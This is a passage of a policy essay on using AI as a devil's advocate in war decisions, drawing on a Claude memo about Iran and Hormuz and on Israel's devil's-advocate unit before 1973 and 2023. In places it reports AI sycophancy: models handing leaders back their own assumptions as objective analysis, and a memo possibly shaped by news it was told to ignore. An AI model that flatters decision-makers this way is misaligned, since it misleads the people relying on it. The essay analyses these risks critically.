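The memo's main warning was about the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. Many analysts had assumed that Iran would not close the strait because it needs the oil revenue. Claude advised the president to drop that assumption. In the long-war scenario, the strait would close within 48 to 72 hours. Drone strikes on a few tankers would be enough to make shipping companies stop using it for insurance reasons, without Iran having to win a naval battle.

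Claude listed alternatives such as sabotage and sanctions but did not recommend a course of action. The memo also set out questions to settle before any order to strike. Had Qatar promised in writing that US forces could keep using their main air base there? Would Israel or the United States decide the targets? What would Washington do if the strait stayed shut for six months? These questions may be the most useful part of the memo, because a president who doubted all its forecasts could still have told someone to find the answers.

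The forecast about the strait looks very good. Strategiecs' *The Strait of Hormuz and Iran's Narrow Window for Maneuvering* cites United Nations figures showing that about 141 ships passed through on the day before the war and only 10 on March 2. Insurance costs drove the early drop in traffic, as Claude had written, and Iranian attacks on ships mattered more later.

### What the memo is worth as evidence

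Claude wrote the memo after the strait had closed, and some later news seems to have got into it. The memo cites an estimate by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service, that Iran could disrupt the strait for one to six months. The estimate was in an internal document that Treene, Cohen and colleagues revealed for CNN on March 20 in *US furiously seeks to avert potential monthslong closure of Strait of Hormuz*. The file with Claude's memo is dated March 23. De Waal checked Claude's sources and found that all of them dated from February 26 or earlier. But a model can use something it has read without citing it, and telling it to ignore later material does not remove it. If the estimate came from later news, some of the memo's confidence about the strait may have too.

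The memo also omits the war of June 2025, eight months earlier, which any Iran specialist would have included. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Iran fired missiles at the American air base in Qatar, and the strait stayed open. Claude drew only on Iran's attacks on Israel in 2024 and the killing of an Iranian general in 2020. It also said that Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, had 150,000 or more rockets, a figure from before Israel destroyed much of that arsenal in 2024.

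The omission matters because June 2025 was the obvious reply to the memo's main warning. A president could have said that he had already bombed Iran once and the strait had stayed open. A good answer is that Iran closed the strait this time because the United States was going for regime change, according to Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A devil's advocate needs to have that answer ready, and the memo does not contain it.

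Claude's most recent evidence was that Iran had tripled its oil exports in mid-February. Soon and Lee (2026), in *Iran Loads 20 Million Barrels of Oil Onto Tankers*, reported this in time, on February 25, as a potential sign that Iran was preparing for an attack. In the memo, Claude treated it as proof that Iran was getting ready to close the strait itself. But Iran might equally have feared that American bombers would hit Kharg Island, the terminal that handles nearly all its oil exports. CSIS's *If Trump Strikes Iran* includes a scenario in which they do. A country expecting either event would load its tankers early, so the loading can't show which one Iran expected. Heuer's method is designed to catch this mistake, which Claude made while writing the sort of memo that a Chief Skeptic would write.

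The prompt also made the task easier because it asked for risks. Officials who want a war would phrase the request differently, and a model prone to sycophancy might then mention the strait in only a single line. De Waal also ran the prompt only once. The same model can give different answers to the same question, so nobody knows whether a second memo would have put the chance of a quick collapse at 10 percent or at 30.

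De Waal also chose the question when he already knew that the war had gone badly, so even a model that always predicts disaster would have looked right. If he had asked for a memo on the eve of the June 2025 strikes, a confident warning about the strait would have been wrong. The probabilities are hard to score even for the war he chose, because two of the scenarios overlap. According to JNS's *Hormuz wasn’t overlooked; it was a tradeoff*, an opinion piece that defends the president's decision, a memorandum of understanding offered a diplomatic way out in mid-June, but it collapsed in early July and the US naval blockade of Iran resumed. That outcome could count as either a long regional war or a stalemate.

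Above all, the test has no human comparison. De Waal says he does not know what Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, told Trump. The danger to the strait was already known. Bloomberg Government's *Why US-Iran Tensions Put Focus on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) named its closure as a possible Iranian response eight days before the war, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly warned Trump about it several times. The memo shows that a model can write a readable and mostly sensible warning in four minutes, but not that the warning would have told the president anything new.

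A better test would use a model with no access to later news and run it many times, with some prompts written by people who favor the attack. Human analysts would get the same file and deadline, and judges would compare the results without knowing who wrote what. The cases would have to include some military actions that went well. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University tried a more structured exercise on a related skill, thinking like the enemy. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes how an off-the-shelf AI played Russia in an invented Arctic crisis against defense attachés from NATO countries. The designers gave it a model of Russia's priorities, institutions and limits on escalation to find out whether it could behave credibly as a state. In this kind of exercise, human opponents can make moves the AI doesn't expect, a difficulty it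 doesn't face when writing a single memo.

### Which failures would go and which would stay

If its objections were good, an AI devil's advocate would remove several reasons that plans go unchallenged. Arthur Schlesinger stopped arguing against the Bay of Pigs invasion to avoid becoming a nuisance, but a model would have kept objecting as long as someone kept asking it to. Checking a plan would not require finding six officers who were free for three weeks. A president could also show the model a secret plan without adding another person who might leak it.

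Other failures have little to do with who writes the objection. In 2013 Gerber's team at Central Command challenged two assumptions in the command's plans, that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban once international troops left and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. The team was right on both, since the Taliban took Kabul in 2021 and Assad stayed in power until the end of 2024. The planners accepted that the team might be right, but they had no process for writing a contingency plan without an explicit order, and nothing required them to show the alternatives to the people deciding. An AI could have delivered the same objections faster, but the planners would have faced the same obstacles.

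Ownership of the devil's advocate could become a bigger problem with an AI than it is with a person. Chivvis and Kavanagh point out that an AI tends to reflect the assumptions of the department that builds it, and that the best-funded departments will build the best ones. The Pentagon could end up owning the AI that reviews its own plans. Human advocates in that position also face pressure to adopt their department's assumptions, but some of them will resign or go to Congress.

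The ease of writing memos with AI also helps the officials whose plans the devil's advocate challenges. A defense secretary who dislikes the AI's memo can have another model write a rebuttal in four minutes. The president then has two fluent papers, and perhaps nobody in the room believes either of them.

Gerber thinks red-team findings should have to go to the commander, and planners should have to explain in writing why they set any aside. US intelligence agencies have had a similar rule for their own analysis since 2015. Such a rule would work just as well for objections from a machine. But Woolley and McConnell do not say who would have to answer the Chief Skeptic, and in DiNapoli's design the red-team agent reports to a president who is free to ignore it.

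## The case against relying on machine dissent

People who distrust machine dissent argue that governments already produce good objections, but leaders who have made up their minds don't use them. A president would be as free to ignore a red-team agent as to ignore the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Critics also fear that an AI could do harm by flattering the leader, drawing whole departments into agreement with it, or raising objections that become an excuse to stop listening to people.

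### The leader has already decided

Nearly fifty years ago the political scientist Richard Betts argued that national security failures often happen after the analysis is done, when a leader chooses which warnings to act on. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* applies this to the American attack on Iran in February 2026. The essay calls the failure "permission capture," meaning that the president gave more weight to voices that allowed him to act than to those that complicated acting, and the people around him learned to supply the permission. If that is right, more objections would not have helped, whether they came from people or from a machine.

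Reporters have reconstructed the advice in unusual detail, though almost entirely from unnamed sources. The fullest account is The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article from April. The White House declined to comment on it. By April, officials knew what the war had done to the oil market, so they had good reason to remember having had doubts. An earlier *New York Times* account, which The News carried soon after the first strikes, is less likely to be shaped by hindsight. It reported that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had warned that a war could bring significant American casualties. It also reported that few people in the inner circle had voiced opposition.

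On February 11 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told Trump in the White House Situation Room that Iran's government would soon be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz. "Sounds good to me," Trump said of the plan. US analysts checked the Israeli case overnight and divided it into four aims. They judged that the United States could achieve the first two, killing the supreme leader and crippling Iran's forces, but that a popular uprising and a new secular government were unrealistic. When Trump heard this the next day, he said regime change would be "their problem" and stayed interested in the first two aims. Caine later told him how hard it would be to secure the strait, but Trump assumed that Iran would give in before closing it.

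Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, gave a similar warning in the Oval Office days before the attack, according to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report. Together the accounts give this picture of what the main advisers told the president:

| Adviser | Reported warning | Reported position on the war |
|---|---|---|
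| Dan Caine, Joint Chiefs | Casualties, depleted weapons stocks, the strait | None; he would carry out the order |
| Tulsi Gabbard, national intelligence | A harder-line successor, the strait, strikes on US forces | None; absent from the final meeting |
| John Ratcliffe, CIA | Regime-change scenarios were "farcical" | None |
| Marco Rubio, State Department and national security adviser | An uprising was not a realistic goal | Against a war for regime change; destroying Iran's missiles was achievable |
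| JD Vance, vice president | Regional chaos, heavy casualties, a betrayal of voters | "A bad idea", but he would support it |
| Pete Hegseth, Defense Department | None | In favor |

Critics of machine dissent can point to cases in which leaders had already been warned by people. Trump had reportedly heard the main warning in Claude's memo, about the strait, from both his top general and his intelligence chief. Several advisers told reporters that he had effectively decided weeks before the final meeting on February 26. Israel's leaders also had warnings before the Hamas attack of October 2023.

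The right-hand column is more awkward for the critics, because Trump had plenty of warnings but very little advice against going to war. At the final meeting, only Vance told him the war was a bad idea. A president cannot fire the vice president, which may have made this easier to say, and Vance also promised his support. Caine thought it was not his role to tell the president what to do. Rubio preferred to keep up economic and diplomatic pressure on Iran but did not try to talk Trump out of the attack. Rubio was also national security adviser, the official Alexander George would have expected to find an advocate for that option.

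The planning group was so small that it excluded the treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to manage an oil shock. Ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) adds that the pared-back National Security Council bypassed the usual planning between departments. So the planning process failed, as did Trump's listening, and nobody can know what he would have done if Caine had told him not to attack.

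The Just Security essay also makes the advice look more one-sided than it was. It rejects the view that Trump faced a contested picture, because most of his senior officials bluntly dismissed regime change. But those officials also told him that the two aims he kept were achievable, so he could reasonably have concluded that they had endorsed half the plan.

Supporters of an AI devil's advocate can reply that its speed would have mattered here. The analysts' critique reached Trump a day after he had said the plan sounded good, and a model could have drafted a rough version while Netanyahu was still in the building. It could also have put the president's key assumption in writing, along with the question of what he would do if Iran closed the strait first. A written list would have separated Caine's remarks, which Trump tended to run together. The general might warn about one part of the operation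 and then mention that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap guided bombs, and Trump seemed to think the second remark cancelled the first. Still, Caine was already encouraging the president to think ahead by repeatedly asking "And then what?"

Trump does sometimes respond to objections. In May 2026 he held off new strikes on Iran, partly because Gulf leaders feared retaliation against their oil facilities, according to Axios' *Trump held meeting on Iran war plans after pausing attack* (2026). He said he had been an hour away from giving the order, but US officials said he had not decided. If they were right, the objection reached him before he made up his mind. The Gulf leaders also had their own oil facilities at risk, while a machine making the same point would have had nothing to lose.

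Dissent can also be useful to people other than the president. Just Security recommends giving Congress a record of the intelligence agencies' prewar assessments, including their disagreements, so that it can check the administration's later statements. A machine's objections could be added to that record and be useful to Congress even if the president had never read them.

### The leader gets back what he put in

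A president who dismisses Caine's warning at least knows that Caine was worried, but if he consults a flattering AI instead, he may believe he has tested his plan when the AI has only repeated his own views. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI could hand leaders back "their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a president asks a model how to make a six-week air campaign succeed. The question assumes that six weeks could be enough, and a helpful model may work within that assumption. It lists phases with risks and percentages. An aide puts the list into a briefing paper, and by the next meeting the six-week timeline looks like a finding rather than the president's own assumption.

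TIME's account of Trump's conversation with Grok about Venezuela shows how an answer can also build trust. Crowds celebrated after the raid, as Grok had reportedly predicted, and officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious". Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) notes that the account rests on anonymous sources and that TIME printed no response from the White House, Elon Musk or his company xAI.

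Grok's forecast was correct, but it covered only the easy part of the question, because whether people cheer on the first night reveals little about who will govern a year later. A president who sees a welcome forecast come true has some reason to trust the next welcome forecast, which may be about a harder country. The Irish Times account describes Trump as especially emboldened by the Venezuela raid when he was considering Iran, but does not connect Grok to that decision. Raw Story's *'Hard to convince him to do anything'* (2026) goes further, portraying Trump as leaning heavily on Grok to shape his decisions, but the aide it quotes was describing Trump's indifference to polling on AI.

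One reply is that people flatter presidents too. At the final meeting on Iran, the White House communications director told Trump that whatever he decided would be the right decision. An AI could improve on that advice without being very independent.

Staff can guard against a model's flattery only if the president consults it through them. They can run a test that they can't run on a cabinet secretary, giving the model the same file twice, once with a note that the president favors the attack and once with a note that he opposes it. If the conclusions change with the note, the model's answer depends on what the president wants, and the staff know to discount it. Better still, they can leave out the president's preference and have someone who opposes the plan write the instructions. In the meeting that TIME describes, Trump was questioning the chatbot himself, and Musk, whose company makes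 it, was in the room.

### A whole government agrees with the machine

Flattery is a problem between one leader and one system, but groupthink could develop even without flattery, because officials throughout the government would rely on the same system.

Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that an AI could worsen groupthink in a crisis meeting. They also doubt that keeping a human in charge of the final decision would be enough to stop the AI from "effectively running the show".

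The effect could be harder to see across several departments. For example, an intelligence analyst might use a model to summarize intercepted messages, and the summary might mistake a military exercise for preparation for an attack. A Pentagon planner might use the same model to draft options, a White House aide might use it to check the planner's work, and the official devil's advocate might run on it too. The president would then see four papers that agree because the same system made the same mistake four times. Unlike the groups Janis described, these officials could dislike one another and still agree.

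Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that shared AI systems create an "algorithmic monoculture", reducing the variety of thinking that commanders need to recognize deception and surprise. They also worry that officers who routinely defer to a system may never learn to judge unclear situations, a skill that takes repeated practice. If the same happened with machine dissent, staff would gradually become worse at finding the flaws that the machine missed.

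Erskine and Jenny Davis argue, in research that Erskine and Miller summarize, that embedding AI systems in government could also weaken a state's capacity to learn as an institution. The state would then respond less to foreign criticism and be less likely to observe international limits on the use of force.

All of this is still prediction. An AI-assisted error in one report almost led US forces to board a Chinese ship, but nobody has documented a whole government settling on a machine's view.

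The best reply comes from Erskine and Miller's own description of the American bureaucracy. The United States has 18 intelligence organizations, many of them jealous of one another, and Erskine and Miller expect them to build separate AI systems. A leader might then receive competing machine assessments, a sort of accidental competitive analysis. But the agencies buy from a small group of companies. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all agreed in late 2024 to open their models to US national security users, and the military's GenAI.mil service launched with Google's Gemini. Using these four suppliers is better than relying on one, provided that their models make different mistakes.

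If officials write down their own judgment before they see the machine's, the machine can't shape it, and any later change of mind is visible. REASON, a program at the US intelligence agencies' research arm, follows roughly this order. Analysts write a report, then an AI system comments on the argument and suggests evidence they overlooked. Britain's defence ministry responded to the official inquiry into the Iraq war with a handbook telling staff that everyone may challenge a plan. The ministry could apply the same rule to an AI's plans, although a junior officer would still need the courage to challenge one.

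### The machine objects so that people needn't

An AI would make it much easier to turn dissent into a ritual, as the White House did with George Ball. Its objections could accompany every decision paper, and after a few months officials might stop paying attention to them. Colleagues could tell an adviser who began to raise a doubt that the AI had already covered it. If the war went badly, the president could show investigators a file of objections as proof of careful deliberation.

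An AI's review could also be used against human dissenters. TIME's *Pentagon Papers* recounts a briefing that Desmond FitzGerald, the CIA's operations chief, gave to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara during the Vietnam War. FitzGerald doubted that the data reflected the real situation. When McNamara asked why, FitzGerald said it was just a feeling. McNamara later gave orders never to let him in again. If an AI had reviewed the data and found nothing wrong, McNamara would have had another reason to dismiss him. But an AI might equally have helped FitzGerald by searching the reports for whatever had made him uneasy, giving him evidence to bring to the meeting.

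A president who believes software can supply objections may see less need for the people who used to supply them. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those constraints. Reluctant officials are one such limitation. A president needs officials to write plans and carry them out, so their doubts can slow the work even when their arguments fail. An AI that has argued against an attack, by contrast, will usually still draft the announcement if asked.

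An AI devil's advocate cannot resign in protest. In April 1980 Cyrus Vance, Jimmy Carter's secretary of state, opposed a military mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. He told Carter that he would resign whether or not it succeeded, and he did. Giving up one of the highest offices in the country showed how strongly he held his view. A model can assign a high probability to a disaster, but it gives up nothing when it issues a warning, whether the warning is serious or trivial.

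No one is accountable for what the AI writes. If Caine advises against a strike and the enemy then attacks, Congress can call him to explain his advice. If an AI gave the same advice, its developer could blame the classified files, the staff who chose the files could blame the developer, and the president could blame both. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders will use AI to escape responsibility. They summarize Mitja Sienknecht's proposal for an advisory oversight body that would let designated people take responsibility for decisions that could not otherwise be attributed to anyone. They also describe work by Sarah Logan, who would use the rules of evidence in international criminal law to assign accountability where AI has replaced the usual records of a decision.

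A defender of machine dissent can reasonably question how much governments would lose by relying on an adviser that cannot resign. Cyrus Vance's resignation did not stop the rescue mission, which failed and left eight American servicemen dead. The Irish Times account of the Iran decision mentions no threat to resign. JD Vance, who thought a war for regime change would be a disaster, promised to support the president. If human advisers rarely use the power to resign, it matters less that a machine lacks it. A machine's objection might even encourage people to add their own, and experimenters have begun testing whether AI helps junior members of a group speak up.

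Under a simple rule, a machine's objection would go to the president only if a named official had checked it and was willing to defend it. This would address much of the accountability problem and filter out trivial objections. But it would return the job of dissenting to human advisers, and those who were afraid to dissent would not sign off on the machine's objections. The president would then see none of them unless the rule allowed unsigned ones through, and he could dismiss those without overruling anyone.

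## Does a permanent right to object get heard? Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit

Israel set up its Devil's Advocate Unit after the surprise attack of 1973 and still had it in 2023, when Hamas attacked by surprise. The unit's head had warned Israel's leaders a few weeks earlier, but they did nothing about the warning. The reasons matter to anyone who wants to give AI the same job.

### The surprise of 1973

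On October 6, 1973, during the Yom Kippur fast, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli military intelligence (Aman) knew a great deal about their preparations but explained it away with a theory that Israelis later called "the conception". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it could deal with the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. According to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), Aman also assumed that Egypt would not start a war it could not win. But President Anwar Sadat did not need to win, because his aim was to trap Israel in a damaging fight and make it negotiate over the Sinai Peninsula.

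The theory had been reasonable at first. Uri Bar-Joseph's Hebrew study *Between Two Failures* describes reports from agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that Egypt's generals would not fight until they could stop Israeli aircraft. But in late October 1972, Sadat told his top commanders that he would not wait for more weapons, and the Mossad's agents supplied a record of the meeting. Aman's chief, Eli Zeira, and the head of its Egypt desk kept to the theory. The following April, excellent sources reported that Egypt would attack in mid-May. No attack came in May after Syria asked for a delay, and the false alarm strengthened Aman's confidence. When Egyptian forces prepared to cross the Suez Canal in October, Aman called it an exercise and attributed the signs that did not fit to Egyptian fear of an Israeli attack.

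Zeira had also promised the cabinet several days' notice of any war. He was counting on listening devices that Israel had planted on Egyptian communication lines, and the leaders who knew about them shared his confidence. But Israel failed to use the devices.

An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, concluded that Aman had received ample warning and ignored it because it clashed with the conception. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, lists the commission's four main remedies: appointing an intelligence adviser to the prime minister from outside the army, strengthening the Foreign Ministry's research unit, setting up an analysis unit in the Mossad, and limiting Aman to military questions. All four would have weakened Aman's dominance, which the commission saw as a primary cause of the failure. Most did not last, because Aman resisted and politicians had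 little wish to fight it. According to Bar (2024), in *7 October*, the Mossad and the domestic security service, Shin Bet, did get their own analysts.

Hanauer and Connell also credit the commission with the idea of a devil's advocate unit, though it is not among the remedies that Roll lists. Aman did create such a unit after the war. This reform was more modest than the others because Aman could employ an internal critic without giving up any authority. Marchio (2023) recounts in *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* that American agencies also tried to make devil's advocacy permanent in the mid-1970s.

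### An office for the opposite view

Israelis call the unit *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from Talmudic debate that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". In an ordinary Aman assessment, analysts give their judgment about the country or group they follow. The unit challenges that judgment by building a case for a different one.

The unit has unusually good access. In September 2023 its papers went to decision-makers in both the army and the government, and its head could speak at Aman's annual strategic review and at a weekly debate in front of Aman's chief. The American red team that Gerber served on had no comparable access. Even the general who ran Aman's research division needed his superiors' permission to send the prime minister a warning letter that autumn.

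The unit also had to find evidence for its objections. Bar, a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, describes a change in how the agencies handled intercepts and other raw reports. Collectors used to send relevant items to the analysts, but as the volume grew, they put everything into a shared pool and analysts pulled out what they thought they needed. People rarely search for evidence against something they already believe. A devil's advocate would have looked for it, but a handful of staff could not have searched for much.

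As the army's chief of staff, Benny Gantz called for a structure that encouraged all ranks to cast doubt and re-examine basic assumptions. But Hanauer and Connell found that by 2023 the unit consisted of one civilian employee and a small number of reservists, far too few to test assessments of every threat that Israel faces. Bar adds that the unit had lost officers and its commander's post had been lowered in rank, until the unit no longer mattered.

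Little of the unit's work before 2023 is public, which makes its record hard to judge. Official reviews examined how Israeli intelligence had handled Iraq and Libya in 2003 and 2004, and how the army had performed in the 2006 war in Lebanon. The recommendations Roll lists from these reviews mostly concern which agency should advise the government, and none mentions the unit. Outsiders would also see almost none of the unit's successes, because if an objection persuaded analysts to correct a paper before they sent it out, only the corrected version would be visible. One famous failure can't show how useful the unit was over fifty years, but it does show in some detail how a government came to ignore a critic it employed.

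### Four warnings in one week

In 2023 Israel's leaders believed that Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza, wanted quiet. Gazans' wages from jobs in Israel and money from Qatar gave Hamas something to lose, and the leaders thought it was too weak to attack with much more than rocket fire. In September 2022 Aman's chief, Aharon Haliva, had publicly predicted that Gaza would stay quiet for at least five years.

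The unit's head attacked this belief four times in seven days. The dates come from a Channel 12 television report, which The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarizes (the IDF is the Israel Defense Forces, the country's military):

- On September 21 he sent out a paper.
- On September 26 he sent out a second paper.
- The same day he made his case in a speech at Aman's annual strategic assessment session.
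- On September 27 he made it again at the weekly debate before Aman's chief.

His central claim was that Hamas would soon start a confrontation with Israel. He pointed to Israel and Saudi Arabia moving towards normal relations, and to signs that the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was recovering. If both trends were bad for Hamas, it had a motive to act before they went further.

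This was a good forecast of Hamas's intentions and a fair one of its timing. But it did not predict the October 7 attack, when Hamas fighters broke through the border fence in huge numbers, killed well over a thousand people and took more than 200 hostages. The published extracts give no date or place and do not describe an invasion. A headline on Channel 12's news site quotes him as imagining "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", the right sort of event but on a much smaller scale.

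The account comes from a letter he wrote on December 3, two months after the attack, when he had good reason to stress what he had got right. But many senior people had received the papers he described, so he could hardly have made them up.

According to the letter, the papers went to all the decision-makers in the military and the political leadership. That doesn't establish who read them, and Hanauer and Connell found no sign that anyone acted on them. By their account, the first known request from a senior leader for a skeptical look at the evidence on Gaza came on the morning of the attack. Herzi Halevi, by then the chief of staff, learned of suspicious signs when his staff woke him at 3:30, about three hours before Hamas attacked. He ordered Aman to go over its information again without assuming that Hamas wanted to avoid war.

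Israel's leaders had heard other warnings that year. Between March and July, Aman sent Prime Minister Netanyahu four letters warning that Israel's bitter dispute over its courts was weakening its ability to deter enemies. In July, the head of Shin Bet telephoned Netanyahu to give him a strategic warning of war. But Bar-Joseph notes that Aman's assessment of Gaza did not change. The devil's advocate was challenging an assumption that these more senior officials had not questioned in their warnings.

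### The people who saw the preparations

Junior analysts and border observers were warning of a much more specific threat. In 2018 and 2022 Israeli intelligence had obtained versions of a Hamas plan to defeat the army's Gaza Division and seize towns in the south. A sergeant known publicly as V, in the signals intelligence unit 8200, saw that Hamas was rehearsing the plan, which the Israelis code-named Jericho Wall. Shortly before the attack V emailed senior intelligence officers that the plan no longer existed only on paper. A lieutenant colonel had responded to V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

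Bar describes a 25-year-old sergeant major who had translated the plan and listed the signs that would show Hamas was about to carry it out. Her superiors kept turning down her requests for a discussion until September 28, when they agreed to hold one after the holidays. The devil's advocate had given his last warning on September 27.

Analysts in the south told senior officers in early September that attempts to breach the fence showed a willingness to escalate. The region's top intelligence officer replied that it wasn't going to happen. At the border, soldiers who watched the fence through cameras, most of them young women, reported people in civilian clothes studying it with maps and digging holes. This happened once or twice a week at first, and almost constantly by the autumn. One commander threatened an observer with a court-martial if she went on talking "nonsense".

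| Who warned | What they warned of | Who heard it |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the Devil's Advocate Unit | Hamas would soon start a confrontation, for political reasons | Senior officers and political leaders |
| Junior and mid-ranking analysts | Hamas was rehearsing a detailed invasion plan and was ready to escalate | Their superiors and the Gaza Division's intelligence staff |
| Border observers | Growing activity along the fence | Their own commanders |

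The devil's advocate could explain why Hamas might want a war, and the sergeants could show how it meant to fight one. Hanauer and Connell note that no analyst seems to have asked whether Hamas's better training signalled new intentions. Leaders would have found the warnings much harder to dismiss together, but the people who knew about the rehearsals worked separately from the devil's advocate, who had access to ministers.

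### What the inquiries found and what has changed

The army published part of its inquiry in February 2025. As Roll summarizes it, the army traced much of Aman's error to the belief that Israel had deterred Hamas and that the group's leader, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet. Contrary evidence was available even in the last hours, but officers did not use it to challenge the belief. In March 2025, Shin Bet said that it had largely misread the signs and had collected too little intelligence in Gaza for years.

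Israeli writers disagree about how much the missing intelligence mattered. In the Hebrew article *The Perfect Storm*, Yossi Kuperwasser argues that the agencies had the information but failed to understand it, because intelligence officers and politicians deeply held a false belief. He wants Aman to rethink how it trains analysts, puts teams together and reviews its own work. Bar-Joseph agrees that the internal mechanisms for checking and doubting failed, as they had in 1973, but thinks the agencies were also severely short of sources. Aman had stopped running agents in Gaza more than a decade earlier. If he is right, even a critic with perfect judgment would have lacked some of the necessary evidence.

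Israel still had no state commission of inquiry in November 2026, when Halevi called for one in a speech in New York. He said that Israel could have prevented the attack and had given Iran priority over Hamas, The Jerusalem Post reported (Eichner, 2026, *Former IDF chief*).

The publicized reforms concern readiness and intelligence collection more than organized dissent. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says*, the army announced in October 2026 that it would prepare for what its enemies can do, whatever it thinks they intend. It had more than doubled the forces on alert and in reserve, and it planned to review its threat scenarios every six months. In *This is the most important lesson the IDF learned from October 7*, Yehoshua (2026) says the central lesson is that the army must be able to fight through a surprise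 as well as prevent one. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* that Aman has doubled the number of intelligence officers in each battalion. According to *First Report*, from the Israeli news site Walla, border observers' reports are to go to Aman routinely, which would close one of the gaps of 2023.

The army also wants a culture in which officers question assumptions. This differs from strengthening the Devil's Advocate Unit because it gives every officer some of the unit's job. The army has brought in more AI too, but for purposes other than challenging Aman's assessments. In response to October 7, it set up an AI division in the directorate that handles communications and cyber defense. The goal of the army's new reserve unit of technology experts, according to the Jerusalem Post, is "efficiency and effectiveness".

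An army that prepares for what an enemy can do, and keeps enough troops on the border, doesn't need a devil's advocate to win an argument about what the enemy wants. But Bar writes that Israel drew much the same lesson after 1973 and let it erode. Israel also underestimated Hamas's abilities in 2023, expecting an invasion force of a few dozen, so somebody has to challenge estimates of ability as well. *Between Two Debacles* (2026), a Hebrew essay on Ynet, concludes that Israel's understanding of its enemies had not substantially improved three years after the attack.

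### Why the warnings failed, and whether a machine's would have

The unit's small size and low rank are its easiest faults to fix, but they can't explain much. In 1973 the Mossad's chief, Zvi Zamir, took part in the prime minister's security discussions and gave a correct warning, which the government did not heed. In 2023 the unit's head got his papers to top officials and spoke in front of Aman's chief. This access, which Chester Bowles lacked over the Bay of Pigs, made no visible difference. An AI would have solved the staffing problem, because it could have tested every assessment on Iran, Lebanon, the West Bank and Gaza each week, while the unit's one employee and some reservists had to choose which to test. But Aman's chief would have decided the AI's rank.

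Another possibility is that people had learned to discount the unit. Everyone who received the September papers knew that their author's job was to object, and readers should give such papers less weight the more often the author objects when nothing is wrong. This may well have happened, but it is a guess about what the recipients were thinking. It also doesn't explain how the sergeants were treated. V and the border observers were authentic dissenters, and their superiors treated them worse than anyone treated the devil's advocate.

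If the problem was that objections were discounted, a model that objected more often would probably have made it worse. Its best defense against being discounted would be a track record. Hanauer and Connell point out that the wording of Israeli warnings ranged from bare reports to confident alarms, which made each one easier to dismiss. American agencies tie terms like "very likely" to percentages. A model could put a percentage on each objection and build a track record by forecasting dozens of smaller events, such as whether Gaza would see rocket fire that month. People could do this too, but the unit had too few staff.

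The warnings may also have been too general. A minister who read that Hamas would soon start a confrontation could take "soon" to mean a week or a year, and "confrontation" to mean another round of rockets, which Israel was good at shooting down. In the Hebrew article *How Did Warning of War Disappear from Israel's Security Concept?*, Guterman, Siman-Tov and Eran argue that over decades the intelligence services became less able to describe an approaching danger in a way that moves people to act. Yet small steps would have helped. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, who commanded one of the first battalions to respond, said that with an hour's notice he could have put security squads on alert and closed the roads. The September papers could at least have prompted a search for signs that Hamas was getting ready, and the sergeant major had already listed the signs to look for.

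A model would have had its best chance of doing better here. If it had been given the Jericho Wall plan, V's emails and the observers' reports, it could have compared them overnight and shifted the argument from Hamas's motives to the fence. But it might not have had all the reports, because Bar says that many reports of the exercises never got from the Gaza Division up to Aman. It would also have raised false alarms. Observers had been reporting rehearsals for months, so a model told to look for an attack might well have warned of one in the spring and again in the summer, and perhaps on the Lebanese border too. By late September its readers could have been as tired of its warnings as Aman was of Egyptian exercises in 1973.

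Bar counts automation among the causes of the failure. Aman disbanded its open-source intelligence unit in 2021 on the grounds that automatic translation and AI had made it unnecessary. Two years later, Israeli intelligence almost entirely ignored videos posted by Hamas in which fighters stormed a mock Israeli village. Language models now handle Arabic far better than the tools of 2021 did, but they still can't analyze material that nobody gives them.

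The widespread belief that Hamas would stay quiet explains more of the evidence than anything else. Officials held it at every level from the prime minister down to the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, who in late September had a report of weekly drills by six Hamas battalions and still concluded that Hamas would keep the peace. Netanyahu's government also based policy on it, letting Qatar send Hamas money partly to keep Gaza calm. Officials held to the belief even in the last hours before the attack. Shin Bet had arranged for Hamas to end up with Israeli SIM cards so that their activation would serve as an alarm. When dozens were activated in the early hours of October 7, senior officials discussed it by telephone without concluding that Hamas was mobilizing. Hanauer and Connell doubt that any amount of money or staff could have made the unit persuasive.

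That may be too gloomy, because Halevi did order a skeptical review once he had something concrete in front of him. A rule like the one Gerber wants could have required a named officer to answer the September 21 paper within a week by stating what Aman would expect to see if Hamas were preparing for war. A serious answer would have closely resembled the sergeant major's list, and some of the signs on that list were already present. Without such a rule, an AI's paper would probably have gone unanswered, as the human one did.

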